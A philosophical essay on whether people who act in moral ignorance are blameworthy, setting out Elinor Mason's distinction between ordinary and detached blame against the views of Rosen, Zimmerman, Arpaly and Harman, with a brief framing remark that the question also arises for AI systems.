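# Ordinary and detached blame for moral ignorance, in human outsiders and AI systems

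## Why moral ignorance is a problem for blame

A person acts in moral ignorance when she knows the relevant non-moral facts about what she is doing but does not know, or does not grasp, that it is wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person is to blame, and they have mostly discussed human examples, such as slaveholders in societies where nobody questioned slavery, a dictator's son, and a murderer without remorse. Elinor Mason has proposed that only a detached kind of condemnation may be appropriate for people like these, and not ordinary blame, in which we ask the wrongdoer for remorse. The same question arises for an AI system that does harm while representing the facts correctly, and such a system shares no upbringing with the people it harms. The arguments are easiest to follow in the human cases they were developed for.

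### Ignorance of fact and ignorance of morality

Elinor Mason (2015), in *Moral ignorance and blameworthiness*, imagines someone who pulls a lever, setting off a device that kills puppies. If the person did not know about the device, and had no way of knowing or suspecting, they are not to blame. But if they knew all about the device and did not know that killing puppies is bad, most of us are much less ready to excuse them.

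Ignorance of fact excuses an agent, provided she is not at fault for being ignorant. In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, Harman (2011) describes Anne, who spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee, believing it is sugar. If Anne is not to blame for the mistake, it seems she is not to blame for the poisoning. The same applies to a doctor who mistakenly prescribes the wrong treatment. Talbert (2013) points out in *Unwitting Wrongdoers and the Role of Moral Disagreement in Blame* that this doctor still knows she owes her patient the best care, and that her mistake is about medicine. A morally ignorant doctor would not know that it is wrong to give a patient the wrong drug on purpose.

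Moral ignorance can also take a less obvious form. In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, a set of draft notes, Gideon Rosen (1999) describes a woman called Bonnie who elbows aside a parent with two children in the rain and takes their cab. She later explains calmly that she knew she had no right to it and didn't much care. Rosen counts her as ignorant too because, although she can state the rule, he thinks she does not know how much other people's rights and welfare matter. He admits that this is tendentious. The classification is very important because it makes plain selfishness a kind of ignorance.

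### Blameworthiness, blame and punishment

Even if an act was wrong, the agent may not be blameworthy. Rosen gives the example of a kleptomaniac who steals a candy bar. She acts wrongly, and we may at first feel indignant, but the indignation tends to fade when we learn that she has a disorder that interferes with her self-control. Perhaps it shouldn't fade, but the fact that we can ask whether it should is enough to show that wrongdoing and blameworthiness are different.

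Judging a person blameworthy means judging that blame would fit her. Blaming her is a further step, which Rosen and many others identify with an emotion such as resentment or indignation. Either can occur without the other, since I can judge a long-dead slaveholder blameworthy and feel very little, or fume at a driver who did nothing wrong. Punishment is different from both. Mason observes that an international criminal court would not consider a dictator's childhood, since we expect the same crime to bring the same sentence, but his childhood may still make us uneasy about how much he is to blame.

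Much of the vocabulary here comes from P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), which gave the name "reactive attitudes" to resentment, indignation, gratitude and similar attitudes. Michelle Mason's *Attitudes, Reactive* (2013) defines them as responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show one another. In her example, a stranger on a crowded bus steps on your toe. You are in great pain and may well be angry. If the bus had lurched and thrown him onto your foot, it would hurt just as much, but you would have nothing to resent because he would have shown you no disregard.

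The lurch of the bus is an excuse because it shows that the stranger's act did not express ill will. You could still properly resent him for another act. An exemption, by contrast, makes someone an inappropriate target for any resentment, and small children are the usual example. Teaching material from The Open University adds that some people are exempt only temporarily, when they are not themselves, while others are exempt because of who or how they are.

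We take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards someone who is exempt. We see him as someone to manage, treat or avoid, and no longer as a party to a relationship. In the passage that Elinor Mason quotes, Strawson allows this attitude to include repulsion, fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but none of the feelings that belong to dealing with another person as a participant. This attitude is ours rather than a fact about him, and according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, we sometimes take both the objective and the participant attitude towards the same person.

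Moral ignorance does not fit easily into either of these grounds for withholding blame. The slaveholder who whips a slave does so intentionally, so his case is unlike that of the lurching bus. He is also a competent adult who runs a household, so it is odd to class him with small children.

### The cases

Mason works with four kinds of wrongdoer.

Ancient slaveholders bought and sold people who had lost a battle or failed to pay a debt. On Rosen's account of the ancient Near East, everyone agreed that being a slave was a misfortune, but nobody thought to object to slavery on principle.

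The philosopher Susan Wolf invented the character JoJo in 1987. His father Jo, an evil dictator, raises him to admire and copy Jo's rule. JoJo grows up cruel and ruthless and never questions what he learned.

*Robert Harris* was a real man, whom Gary Watson discussed in the same year. He had a horrendous childhood, murdered two people in cold blood, and showed no remorse. Harris claimed to know right from wrong, so he is not a clear case of moral ignorance, but Mason thinks he lacked something, perhaps the ability to understand the practical force of moral reasons.

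Mason uses the term *moral outliers* for people who had a normal upbringing and moral education and who sincerely think their appalling acts are permissible. She suggests as examples executives who market infant formula aggressively in poor countries or pay for military repression to protect oil interests, and, at the extreme, people who start wars. She grants that many such people partly know that what they do is wrong, but the hard case is someone who doesn't know it at all.

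### Rosen and Zimmerman: no blame without a knowing wrong

Rosen and Michael Zimmerman have each defended an argument that nearly all these people are blameless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* both reconstruct it roughly as follows.

1. A wrongdoer either knows, as she acts, that she ought not to do it, or she acts from ignorance.
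2. If she acts from ignorance, she is to blame for the act only if she is to blame for the ignorance.
3. Nobody can choose directly what to believe. So she is to blame for her ignorance only if it came from something she did or failed to do earlier, such as not asking a question that she ought to have asked.
4. That earlier lapse has to pass the same test. She is to blame for it only if she knew at the time that it was wrong, or if it came from some still earlier ignorance for which she is to blame.
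5. So either the chain ends at a moment when she knowingly did wrong, or she is blameless.

The name for such a moment is "clear-eyed akrasia": acting against one's own conscious judgement of what one ought, all things considered, to do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the chain with John, who works at a fitness centre. He presses a wall button he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. John had thrown away the operating booklet without reading it. If he knew when he threw it away that he ought to read it, and what might happen if he didn't, he is to blame for Mary's injury. If he never thought about this, we have to look for an earlier failing for which he is to blame, and there may not be one.

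So far the argument has covered only ignorance of fact. Rosen's *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) makes the controversial move of extending the principle to moral ignorance. Zimmerman gives one reason to accept this extension. An angry man can be aware that he ought to stop, which is why we can blame him for what he does in anger even if he did not choose to be angry. But someone acting from moral ignorance cannot be aware that his act is wrong.

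Rosen's own case rests more on fairness. In the 1999 notes he imagines an American father called Smith who, around 1952, saves to send his sons to college but puts nothing aside for his daughters, because everyone he takes seriously thinks the same way. Smith treats his daughters unfairly, but to see this he would have had to work out by himself what took geniuses and activists decades. Rosen thinks it unreasonable to hold that failure against him. An ancient slaveholder would have had to be "a moral genius" to see that he was doing wrong. Rosen recommends condemning what such a man does and regretting that history produces such things, without holding it against him, a response close to Strawson's objective attitude.

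This argument excuses a surprising number of people. Mason counts among them the slaveholders, the mid-century sexists, JoJo and the moral outliers, and probably Harris. Harman adds a businessman who has discussed his ruthless methods at length with his brother and concluded that they are good for the economy, and a man from a Mafia family who kills a shopkeeper for refusing to pay protection. If Bonnie is ignorant too, then so is anyone who considers a wrong and decides that self-interest comes first. Even apparent akrasia may not be genuine. Rosen notes that the ordinary weak-willed person often talks himself out of his better judgement just before he acts, which is very hard to distinguish from acting against it. He concludes that we can seldom be confident that anyone is blameworthy. Zimmerman, and Neil Levy after him, conclude that people are rarely blameworthy for ignorant wrongdoing.

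It is fairly easy to show that some of these wrongdoers are to blame after all. Harman asks us to imagine Alice, who thinks it equally likely that the powder on her spoon is sugar or cyanide, and stirs it into Bob's coffee anyway. Alice does not know that she is poisoning him, but she is plainly to blame, however she came to be uncertain. So ignorance alone does not excuse, though a false belief might. This excuse is therefore unavailable to anyone who merely suspected that he might be doing wrong. It also seems too strict to require that wrongdoers consciously judge their act to be wrong at the time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Ishtiyaque Haji's example of Tara, who believes she shouldn't drink a third gin and tonic but drinks it without that thought crossing her mind. Michele Moody-Adams, writing before Rosen, argued that people who profit from a practice often take care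 not to find out that it is wrong. Mason agrees, and gives the example of a chief executive who says to bring him the profits and not tell him how they were made.

None of this applies to someone who sincerely has no idea that he is doing wrong. William FitzPatrick tried to show that such a person can be blamed, using the example of Mr. Potter, the grasping businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. Suppose Potter thinks his conduct is permissible. He had every opportunity to learn otherwise, and only vices such as arrogance and incuriosity prevented him, so on FitzPatrick's view we can reasonably expect him to have known better. Levy replied, and Talbert agrees, that Potter already gives opposing opinions exactly as much attention as he thinks they deserve, so from his perspective he has no reason to listen harder. Alexander Guerrero complains that the slaveholder misses what is obvious,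 and Mason similarly objects that it is obvious to us but was not to him. I think these replies succeed, and if they do, anyone who wants to blame the sincerely ignorant has to reject step 2 outright.

### Arpaly, Harman and Angela Smith: ignorance as a form of ill will

Nomy Arpaly, Elizabeth Harman and Angela Smith do reject it. Following Strawson, they hold that blame responds to quality of will, meaning the regard or disregard for others that a person's conduct expresses. They think a person can show disregard without believing she is doing wrong.

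On Arpaly's view, as Harman states it, an action is blameworthy when it results from caring too little about what is morally significant, such as other people's suffering. This kind of caring differs from wanting to be a moral person, since someone can want that very much and still care about the wrong things. Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes he is doing wrong. She gives Huck credit because he is responding to Jim's humanity. If Huck's false moral belief does not cancel the credit he is due, it is hard to see why a slaveholder's false moral belief should cancel the blame.

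Harman extends the idea from actions to beliefs. Believing that something is wrong because it makes people suffer is one way of caring about their suffering, and failing to believe it can be a way of not caring. We can then blame the slaveholder without finding a time when he neglected to inquire, because his ignorance is itself part of his fault. Angela Smith extends this to some ignorance of fact. On her view, forgetting a friend's birthday can reveal how little the friend matters to you.

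Talbert defends the same conclusion from the victim's point of view. In *It's a Wonderful Life*, Potter keeps $8,000 that George Bailey's uncle has mislaid, hoping to ruin George. George resents Potter for trying to harm him for gain. Learning that Potter considers this permissible would give George no reason to stop resenting him.

The theory has a gap, which Harman herself points out in *When is Failure to Realize Something Exculpatory?* (2017). Sam the slaveholder seems blameworthy because he knows that he keeps slaves, and keeping slaves is wrong whether or not he knows it is wrong. Emily is an engineer at a collapsed building with ten people trapped inside. She knows the physics and where every wall and person is, and those facts together imply that a certain plan would save all ten. The reasoning is difficult and time is short, so she settles for a plan that saves nine. On Harman's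 account of wrongness, Emily also knows facts about her action that are enough to make it wrong, yet she is clearly blameless. Harman considers ways of explaining the difference, including the natural one that Emily cares about the tenth person and Sam does not care about his slaves, and concludes that they do not succeed. She does not think this should shake our confidence that Sam is to blame.

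A more damaging objection concerns whether people are in a position to see that what they are doing is wrong. Harman's paper also describes Harry, who keeps making advances to a subordinate after she has rebuffed each one. In one version he does so before anyone has the concept of sexual harassment, and Harman finds no reason there to think him blameless, because he knew what he was doing. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *Moral ignorance and the social nature of responsible agency*, considers the same kind of workplace but argues that coining the concept was a collective achievement, and that without it neither the men nor the women fully understood what the men were doing, although all the facts were in plain view. He thinks the harassers' blameworthiness depends on whether they had a fair opportunity to see the wrong, which their society partly determined.

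Rosen, Levy and FitzPatrick, despite their differences, think it unfair to blame someone who could not reasonably have been expected to do better. Talbert sees nothing unfair in resenting someone who knowingly and deliberately hurt you, even if they could not have been expected to know that it was wrong. More examples are unlikely to settle this disagreement, because each side interprets the same examples according to its own idea of what blame is for.

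Mason agrees with Arpaly and Harman that a bad will is enough for some kind of blame, but she objects that their approach treats different cases alike. On such views, blame depends on whether an attitude is attributable to the agent, in the sense that it reflects what he values. The slaveholder's callousness and JoJo's cruelty are attributable to them in this sense, as are the attitudes of Harris and the moral outliers. How they came to have these attitudes doesn't matter, so these views count all of them as fully blameworthy. Harman accepts something close to this and says that these people had bad luck, because their circumstances made them morally bad in some respects. Arpaly is a partial exception. She would not blame a boy from an isolated sexist community whose false moral belief was a rational response to his evidence, and the slaveholders might escape blame for the same reason.

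Most people's reactions are less uniform than that. We hesitate over the slaveholders because everyone around them agreed with them, over JoJo because he learned so little of anything else, and over Harris because of what his childhood did to him. We hardly hesitate over the moral outliers. These reactions only show how the cases strike us, and someone who thinks origins are irrelevant can attribute the hesitation to pity. Still, anyone who excuses all four has to explain away our condemnation, and anyone who condemns them all equally has to explain away our reluctance. Rosen and Harman treat blame as a single thing that either fits a person or does not. Their dispute leaves open whether any one kind of blame could fit the Sumerian lord, JoJo, Harris and the oil executive alike.

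## How ordinary blame and detached blame differ

In 2015, Mason described two ways of being blameworthy, each with its own kind of blame, and she later built a larger theory around them in *Ways to be Blameworthy* (2019). On her account, we blame people in the ordinary way when they share our basic moral outlook but have not tried hard enough to live up to it, and we ask them to admit the wrong and feel remorse. Detached blame is mainly for people who lack that outlook, whom we condemn without asking anything of them.

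### Ordinary blame and the duty to try

Mason's *Ways to be Blameworthy* begins with what people ought to do and works towards blame from there. In their review of the book, Björnsson and Bykvist (2020) explain the reasoning with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor has three drugs. Drug A will partly cure her patient. One of B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot find out which is which. The sensible choice is A, and a doctor who gambled on B would deserve no praise, even if B turned out to be the cure. On the most objective theory of right action, however, she ought to prescribe whichever drug will cure him completely. Mason concludes that the obligation relevant to praise and blame must be one that people can act on with the information they have. She calls it a subjective obligation, an obligation to try to do well by Morality.

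Morality with a capital M means the broadly correct moral outlook, which Mason takes to be roughly the one most people share. If our obligation were only to follow our own consciences, a conscientious fanatic would be doing what he ought to do, and we would have to praise him for it. So Mason restricts the obligation to people with a sufficient grasp of Morality, though they may still be wrong about a good deal. JoJo lives by his father's code and does not aim to do well by Morality, so he cannot be slack in pursuing that aim.

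Besides having good intentions, someone who is trying takes the steps she thinks most likely to work and stays alert to signs that she has got something wrong. In a review of *Ways to be Blameworthy*, Flanders quotes Mason's remark that belief is static whereas trying is "dynamic, continuous". This explains why a sincere belief does not always protect a person from blame. Suppose a manager believes that he promotes people fairly, but he formed this convenient belief in a hurry and has never tested it. If he were trying to be fair, he would have checked who gets promoted.

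Mason also thinks that nobody can try to do something without knowing, at some level, that she is trying. She calls this a reflexivity requirement. The knowledge can be tacit, as when someone goes on trying to keep a promise for months while rarely thinking about it. Similarly, a person can fail to try only if she understands the standard and accepts that it applies to her. Mason requires knowledge of Morality but allows it to be tacit. Carlsson (2021) points out in *A Review of Elinor Mason's Ways to be Blameworthy* that this puts her between Rosen and Zimmerman, who excuse almost everyone, and Arpaly and Harman, who excuse very few people.

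Ordinary blame is therefore for people who fail by their own moral standards, including anyone who would have seen the problem with a little more thought. Mason's real-life example is Tony Blair. She finds it plausible that he knew, at some level, that many things he did as prime minister were wrong, and that much of his ignorance was motivated. In her view, he understood what morality required but did not try hard enough.

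If someone failed to try, ignorance and lack of control cannot excuse her, because she was only obligated to attempt what she could with the information and control she had. Circumstances can still mitigate blame. For someone with severe depression, merely thinking that she ought to phone her mother might count as trying, even if she never picks up the phone.

Mason follows the philosopher Michael McKenna in treating blame as part of a conversation. *Indifference as excuse* (2023), which builds on and criticises her account, describes this conversation. The blamer says, in effect, that the wrongdoer knows perfectly well this was wrong and should own up to it. The wrongdoer sincerely apologises, and the blamer may then forgive her. The blamer is reminding the wrongdoer of something she already knows, acting "as a proxy for her own conscience", in a phrase of Mason's that the paper quotes.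 Someone without a grasp of Morality cannot be reminded in this way, which is Mason's main reason for keeping ordinary blame within the moral community.

When Mason says that the blamer expects remorse, she means that the blamer is entitled to it, not that the blamer predicts it. You can blame your brother for missing a funeral while being quite sure that he will sulk. Mason thinks the entitlement comes from membership in the moral community, because anyone who wants to remain in good standing there has to accept blame and take part in these exchanges. As Carlsson notes, she presents this as a condition of belonging rather than a further moral duty.

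### Detached blame and the husband who does not love his wife

We turn to detached blame when we can't have such a conversation. It can be an emotion, such as disdain, repugnance, contempt or anger. It can also be a change in the relationship, in which we expect less of the person or keep away from him. According to *Indifference as excuse*, Mason thinks we keep away partly to protect ourselves and partly to avoid condoning what he does.

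The word "detached" describes the blamer's distance from the wrongdoer, but the blamer's feelings can still be fierce. In her 2015 paper, Mason says that we denounce the moral outliers "in the strongest terms". She considers detached blame harsher than ordinary blame because it usually involves complete alienation from the wrongdoer, but milder because it usually involves no demand that he make amends.

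In that paper, the fault we respond to is a bad will. The agent must have a morally bad attitude that is attributable to him, which for Mason means that it is connected, however loosely, to his judgements about what matters. He need not be conscious of the attitude or able to give reasons for it. An attitude that a hypnotist implanted yesterday would not count, and neither would a stray impulse unrelated to anything he values. JoJo's cruelty does count, because it fits with everything he believes about how to rule.

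Mason's most useful illustration is a character that Rosen invented to challenge views like hers. Kleinbart is telling a funny story at a dinner party. It is too personal and upsets his wife, but he doesn't notice because he doesn't care very much about her. Yet he is a dutiful husband who would never knowingly offend her. He knows that indifference dulls sympathy, so he takes care to be somewhat more attentive than he would otherwise be. Rosen stipulates that Kleinbart was neither negligent nor reckless in starting or continuing the story. Blaming a man whose every deliberate act was good seems unfair to Rosen, though he admits that he has no decisive argument.

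Mason partly agrees. Kleinbart's wife cannot blame him in the ordinary way, because he has done nothing deliberately bad and there is no point in raising it with him. But she can still blame him for being a husband who does not love her. It makes no difference to her that he did not choose to be one. An apology for the story would be irrelevant, and he is already making all the effort she could ask for.

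Kleinbart shows that a fault in what someone is can be separate from a fault in what he does. He is a less convincing model for outsiders such as JoJo, because he knows that husbands should be considerate and works at it. Mason grants that she is stretching the analogy when she says that he and his wife are not in a community of shared values. If his wife told him why she was unhappy, he would understand her and might well be ashamed. So detached blame can fit someone who is able to hold a moral conversation, provided he was already trying to overcome the fault. Björnsson and Bykvist describe a similar case from the book, in which someone does her best to control her racist motives and sometimes fails. She earns ordinary praise for the attempt and detached blame for the failure.

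For this reason Mason calls blame "patchy", as Flanders reports. We may blame one person in both ways for different parts of his conduct. Mason already treated the American father of 1952 this way. He probably knew deep down that some of what he did was wrong, and we can blame him for that in the ordinary way. But she thought only detached blame was appropriate for the sexism he shared with nearly everyone around him.

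| | Ordinary blame | Detached blame |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Someone with a sufficient grasp of Morality | Usually someone without one, but sometimes an insider such as Kleinbart |
| Fault | Not trying hard enough to do well by Morality | A bad will that is the agent's own |
| Expression | A reproach addressed to the wrongdoer | Disdain, repugnance, anger or withdrawal |
| Expected response | Acknowledgement and remorse | None |
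| What defeats it | Evidence that the agent did try, or has no grasp of Morality | Evidence that the attitude is not really the agent's own, or that bad formative circumstances damaged him |

The entry for the fault in detached blame follows the 2015 paper, and the book goes further. It describes Bill, who grew up in a completely isolated and sexist community, much like the boy in Arpaly's example. He sincerely believes that women are too silly to have power or responsibility, but he feels no hostility towards them and has not avoided any evidence. Mason thinks that detached blame fits Bill because he acts wrongly and stands by what he does. Julia Driver, in *Understanding blame* (2024), takes Mason to be extending blame here to people who do not have a poor quality of will in the normal sense. She also suggests that Bill may have a bad will after all, whoever is responsible for his having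 it, because his low opinion of women is part of his outlook and he fully endorses it. This seems the better description, because if nothing were wrong with Bill's will, it would be hard to say why he deserves disdain when all he needs is better information.

Mason has a third category, extended blame, for people who tried hard enough but still did something bad, either by accident or because of a bias or bad motive of their own. Her main example is Perdita, who borrows a friend's necklace and loses it because she forgets where she put it. Perdita was not careless and bore her friend no ill will. Mason thinks she should still accept her friend's blame and allow herself to feel remorse, because friendship requires that kind of investment and because it is unclear how far a slip like this is an exercise of her agency. Another review, Metapsychology's *Ways to be Blameworthy*, notes that extended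 blame has no corresponding form of praise. Carlsson doubts that friendship demands so much. Perdita could apologise, say how sad she is and offer to pay for the necklace, and a friend who insisted on remorse as well would seem harsh. He also questions whether remorse is fitting here. If it is, Perdita looks blameworthy in the ordinary way, and if it is not, the needs of the friendship are the wrong kind of reason for feeling it. By the book's definitions, Kleinbart may now belong in this category too, since he tried and then hurt his wife inadvertently.

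### From knowing better to "should have known better"

In 2015 Mason said that ordinary blame was "pretty much what Zimmerman and Rosen say it is", a response to people who act against their own judgement. Her main amendment was that they need not be fully aware of doing so. An inkling that something is wrong is enough, as with a chief executive who doesn't want to hear how the profits were made. A person with no inkling could be blameworthy only in the detached way, which she then called "objective".

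The book changed the name to "detached" and relied on background knowledge of Morality. Mason (2024) then moved further from Rosen in *Replies to Driver, Johnson King and Markovits*. She now says that people can deserve ordinary blame without knowing that what they are doing is wrong, even in the way that someone might know about a spouse's affair and pretend not to. It is enough that they should have known better, meaning that a better answer was available from basic starting points they already accept, and that they would have reached it if they had tried harder, though laziness or bitterness may have got in the way.

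One of Mason's examples is an otherwise wonderful aunt who is a bit homophobic. Presumably the aunt already believes that people deserve kindness and that it is good to have someone to love, but has never applied these beliefs to the two men next door. JoJo has no such beliefs to start from. He could not reach a better view by himself however hard he tried, though a long education might get him there. Mason accepts that there will be borderline cases between the aunt and JoJo, but she is confident that most people in the world are on the aunt's side of the line.

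This revision changes which kind of blame some people face. In 2015 Mason supposed that the father of 1952 believed, through no culpable fault, that girls have a different path in life, so she gave him only detached blame for his sexism. Under the 2024 test, the kind of blame he faces depends on whether he could have reached a better view from what he already accepted. He thought that a father should help his children get a start in life, and his daughters were his children. The step from there to helping his daughters looks short, and if it is, he now faces ordinary blame. Rosen would say that it looks short only because other people spent decades taking it. Mason does not discuss this father in her replies, but she does say there that most people with sexist views should know better.

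The revision also exposes Mason to an argument she once used against FitzPatrick, who had said that Potter should have known better. Mason replied that this could only mean either that Potter acted wrongly, which nobody disputed, or that he was aware at some level that he was going wrong. If he had no such awareness, Rosen's objection stood. We can now ask, in the same way, why we should hold it against the aunt that she didn't reconsider her view if it never occurred to her that she needed to.

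Mason can answer that the aunt is trying to be a decent person, and that this aim commits her to checking. Someone who wants to be a good cook but never tastes her food falls short by her own standards, even if tasting never occurs to her. The claim that the aunt should have known therefore rests on standards she accepts, whereas the claim about Potter seemed to rest on what a reasonable person would have seen. This is a good answer, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks, as Rosen does, that people are to blame only for failures they knew about at the time.

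### Remorse, demands and moral concern

In defense of Rosen's side, Carlsson thinks we lack voluntary control over whether we act on moral knowledge that stays in the background, because we cannot use it in deciding what to do. He compares this to Angela Smith's example of a woman who forgot a birthday. She would have remembered if she had been less preoccupied or if somebody had prompted her, but nobody did, so at that moment she had no voluntary control over whether she called. Rosen could therefore agree that the wrongdoer should have acted differently, given her own moral beliefs, and still maintain that she has an excuse.

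Control matters to this argument because blame hurts, and it seems wrong to hurt people for what they could not control. Mason replies in the book that suffering is not an essential part of blame. She claims only that blame is fitting, not that wrongdoers deserve the suffering that may come with it. But as Carlsson observes, her kind of blame includes a demand for remorse, which is painful even if causing pain is not the purpose. Mason can reply that accepting blame is part of belonging to the moral community, but Carlsson thinks we can still ask why the community should require its members to feel pain over something they merely overlooked.

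Mason would have much less pain to justify if ordinary blame demanded only recognition of wrongdoing. Björnsson and Bykvist noticed that her book describes the demand in two ways. In one passage the blamer demands both recognition and remorse, and in a later one she expects recognition and only hopes for remorse. On the later version we can blame even Scrooge in the ordinary way, because he can recognise that he has done wrong, although morality never moves him. But this version seems too weak, because someone who says "Yes, that was wrong" and carries on eating her lunch has not given us what we wanted.

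Carlsson's objection is stronger in some cases than in others. If Blair did know at some level that he was doing wrong, he failed at something he accepted as important. It would be strange if recognising this did not hurt, and that pain hardly needs a separate justification. The aunt may sincerely regret her view once she sees that it was mistaken, but it is much less obvious that we may insist on her feeling guilty about the years before. Since the 2024 replies make many more people like her eligible for ordinary blame, Mason has to justify remorse in more cases than she did in 2015.

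Driver accepts that blame often makes a demand, but denies that it has to make one or be part of a conversation. Much blame is private, and it often has a point even when saying it aloud would be a very bad idea. Sometimes a person who blames an ordinary member of the community wants nothing more to do with him. That does not look like an invitation to talk, and Mason cannot classify it as detached blame if detached blame is only for outsiders. Driver also thinks that people can be blameworthy for falling short of what a relationship calls for, without wronging anyone. A woman has every right to refuse to donate bone marrow, but we might well blame her if her sister will die without it. Similarly, a man's partner may reasonably blame him for seldom considering what she wants, but it would be odd for her to demand that he care, because she wants him to want to care.

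Mason's account can accommodate some of these cases. Private blame might still be something one could say to the wrongdoer, just as an unsent letter is still addressed to somebody. Kleinbart also shows that Mason does not reserve detached blame for outsiders, so Mason can say that the person who wants no further contact blames a neighbour in the detached way. The inconsiderate partner is a harder case. He is an insider who could have tried harder, so ordinary blame should fit him, yet a demand seems out of place. Driver considers the reply that this is a complaint rather than blame, but she points out that people are often angry about such failures, and anger is typical of blame.

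*Indifference as excuse* raises a different problem about the conversation, using several versions of Solomon, a philosophy professor in 2023 who ignores the work of his female colleagues. In one version he knows that this is wrong, but he hates being blamed and would deny everything. A conversation with him would be as pointless as one with JoJo. If pointlessness excused JoJo from ordinary blame, it would also excuse this Solomon and many other people. Mason sometimes says that communicative blame would be pointless with outsiders, but she would do better not to rely on that claim. Entitlement gives her a better explanation, because Solomon, unlike JoJo, owes us an acknowledgement by standards he himself accepts, even if we never get it.

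The paper proposes that when we blame someone interpersonally, we tell him, aloud or silently, that we expected more of him. This expectation makes sense only if he had at least some concern for what made his act wrong, so the more indifferent he is, the less we can blame him in this way. The paper accepts that this is counterintuitive and adds that he may still merit detached blame. Like Mason, it holds that there is more than one kind of blame, but it distinguishes the kinds by how much the wrongdoer cares, regardless of what he knows.

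Markovits also wants to replace knowledge with concern, but she draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *On who may be blameworthy, and how* (2024), she argues that Mason should drop the requirement that people know, at some level, whether they are trying. She thinks it excludes too many people whom we would naturally praise or blame from ordinary praise and blame, and that the detached versions are not an adequate substitute. She would let a lack of moral concern be enough for ordinary blame. She also finds it implausible that every politician whose actions we disapprove of is secretly pursuing his own interests. Some believe they are doing good, she argues, though she adds that Mason does not claim otherwise.

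Björnsson and Bykvist had already suggested that blame can be "revelatory". A man who honestly thought he was doing his share may learn from his sister's reproach that he has been neglecting their mother. He sees that she is right, and he is sorry. This seems to be fully successful ordinary blame, even though he did not know beforehand that he was failing. It required that he could recognise the failure once his sister pointed it out.

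The 2024 replies give Mason a partial answer. If the man should have known, by standards he already accepted, ordinary blame fits him whether or not he did know. With that change, her disagreement with Markovits about ordinary people becomes fairly small. They still disagree about someone like JoJo, who plainly lacks moral concern and could not recognise his failure however clearly we explained it. Mason insists that only detached blame fits someone who grew up without any glimpse of true morality. Björnsson and Bykvist note that a theory based on concern could include the same restriction, because a blamer who wants someone to see what he did needs to be talking to somebody who can see it. The case for treating outsiders differently therefore depends on whether the target of blame must be able to take it in, rather than on the knowledge requirement. Talbert and Angela Smith think the target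 need not be able to, because we can blame someone as a protest on behalf of his victim even if he will never understand it. Mason agrees that we can protest this way, but counts it as detached blame.

### Whether detached blame is really blame

Flanders worries that Mason does not always distinguish detached blame from Strawson's objective attitude, and that this makes detached blame look less like a new idea. He thinks the connection between the two may be psychological. We may start by blaming people in a detached way and end up treating them as objects.

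Mason describes detached blame and Strawson's objective attitude as continuous, and she distinguishes them by whether we still see the wrongdoer as an agent. When we blame JoJo in the detached way, we regard his cruelty as his own. If we think long enough about what his father did to him, we may begin to see him as a thing that other people made, and then we have stopped blaming him. This distinction is sound, but strong feelings alone do not show which attitude we are taking, because Strawson allows repulsion and fear within the objective attitude. We also have to consider what the feeling is about. Contempt for JoJo is a response to what he intends. We can fear a flood or a virus, but it would make no sense to despise one, because neither has intentions.

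A sceptic could accept all this and still say that detached blame is only a negative judgement of someone's character. *Indifference as excuse* reports that Zimmerman and Levy have made similar complaints about theories like Arpaly's. Zimmerman thinks such theories offer only a negative moral evaluation and imply nothing about whether anyone deserves punishment. Levy thinks they cannot distinguish being blameworthy for a particular act from being a bad person. Mason's 2015 paper is rather open to this complaint, since she writes there that our attitude to people outside the community "can only be appraisal".

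In the book, detached blame includes more than a judgement. Imagine two of JoJo's cousins who agree that he is cruel. One keeps dining at the palace and feels nothing in particular, while the other despises him and refuses to go. Only the second cousin is blaming him in Mason's sense, although both have given him the same grade. Mason also argues that a mere grade would not depend on the past. A rock is equally hard whether it came from a volcano or a seabed, but when we learn how a murderer's childhood damaged him, our condemnation weakens. This argument is less persuasive, because we may start to feel sorry for him without changing his grade.

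Mason also says, in a passage that *Indifference as excuse* quotes, that we react this way more for one another's benefit than for the benefit of the people we blame. By condemning JoJo, we show each other what we value. That may well be a large part of why we do it, but it can't make the blame fitting, because people could show their values just as effectively by denouncing an innocent man. Detached blame is fair to its target only if something about the target justifies it, such as the cruelty in JoJo's will.

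Whether detached blame counts as blame depends on how we define the word. If blame has to be addressed to somebody, as McKenna's model suggests, detached blame is justified contempt for people who are not, strictly speaking, to blame. If a hostile response to a moral fault is enough, it is blame. Either way, on Mason's account, we may despise JoJo and keep away from him, but we have no basis for demanding that he be sorry.

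Others had distinguished two kinds of responsibility before Mason did in 2015, and she explains how hers differ. Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability, and T. M. Scanlon similarly distinguished attributability from what he called substantive responsibility. Both treat attributability as basic, and both hold that nothing about your past can change what is attributable to you. The other kind of responsibility concerns which sanctions or benefits you are eligible for, and a poor upbringing or a lack of moral capacity can reduce it. Scanlon argues, for example, that someone who became an addict because he never had decent alternatives should not lose his claim to society's help.

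Mason thinks Scanlon's example is about how society should treat people, which is a separate question from whether they are to blame. Many people believe that any addict who needs help should get it, whatever his childhood was like. Neither of Mason's two kinds of blameworthiness is about sanctions. Her ordinary blame depends on whether people fail by their own standards, and she treats attributability as a fallback when ordinary blame is unavailable.

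Mason also disagrees with Watson and Scanlon about what can weaken each kind of blame. They think a lack of moral capacity reduces accountability. In Mason's view it has no effect on detached blame, and the moral outliers, who presumably lack some of that capacity, fully deserve such blame. Watson and Scanlon hold that a damaging history does not affect attributability, while Mason thinks it can weaken detached blame, because it makes us doubt how far the person is the author of what he does. If she is wrong about this, detached blame is Watson's attributability with some hostile feelings added, and it would fit JoJo and the oil executive equally well.

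## Deciding whether an agent is inside the moral community

Mason asks for remorse only from members of the moral community, and a sufficient grasp of Morality makes someone a member. But people understand morality to different degrees. A man may be scrupulous about debts and promises yet have very little idea what he owes his wife. Mason therefore has to say how much understanding is enough.

### Trying harder and being taught

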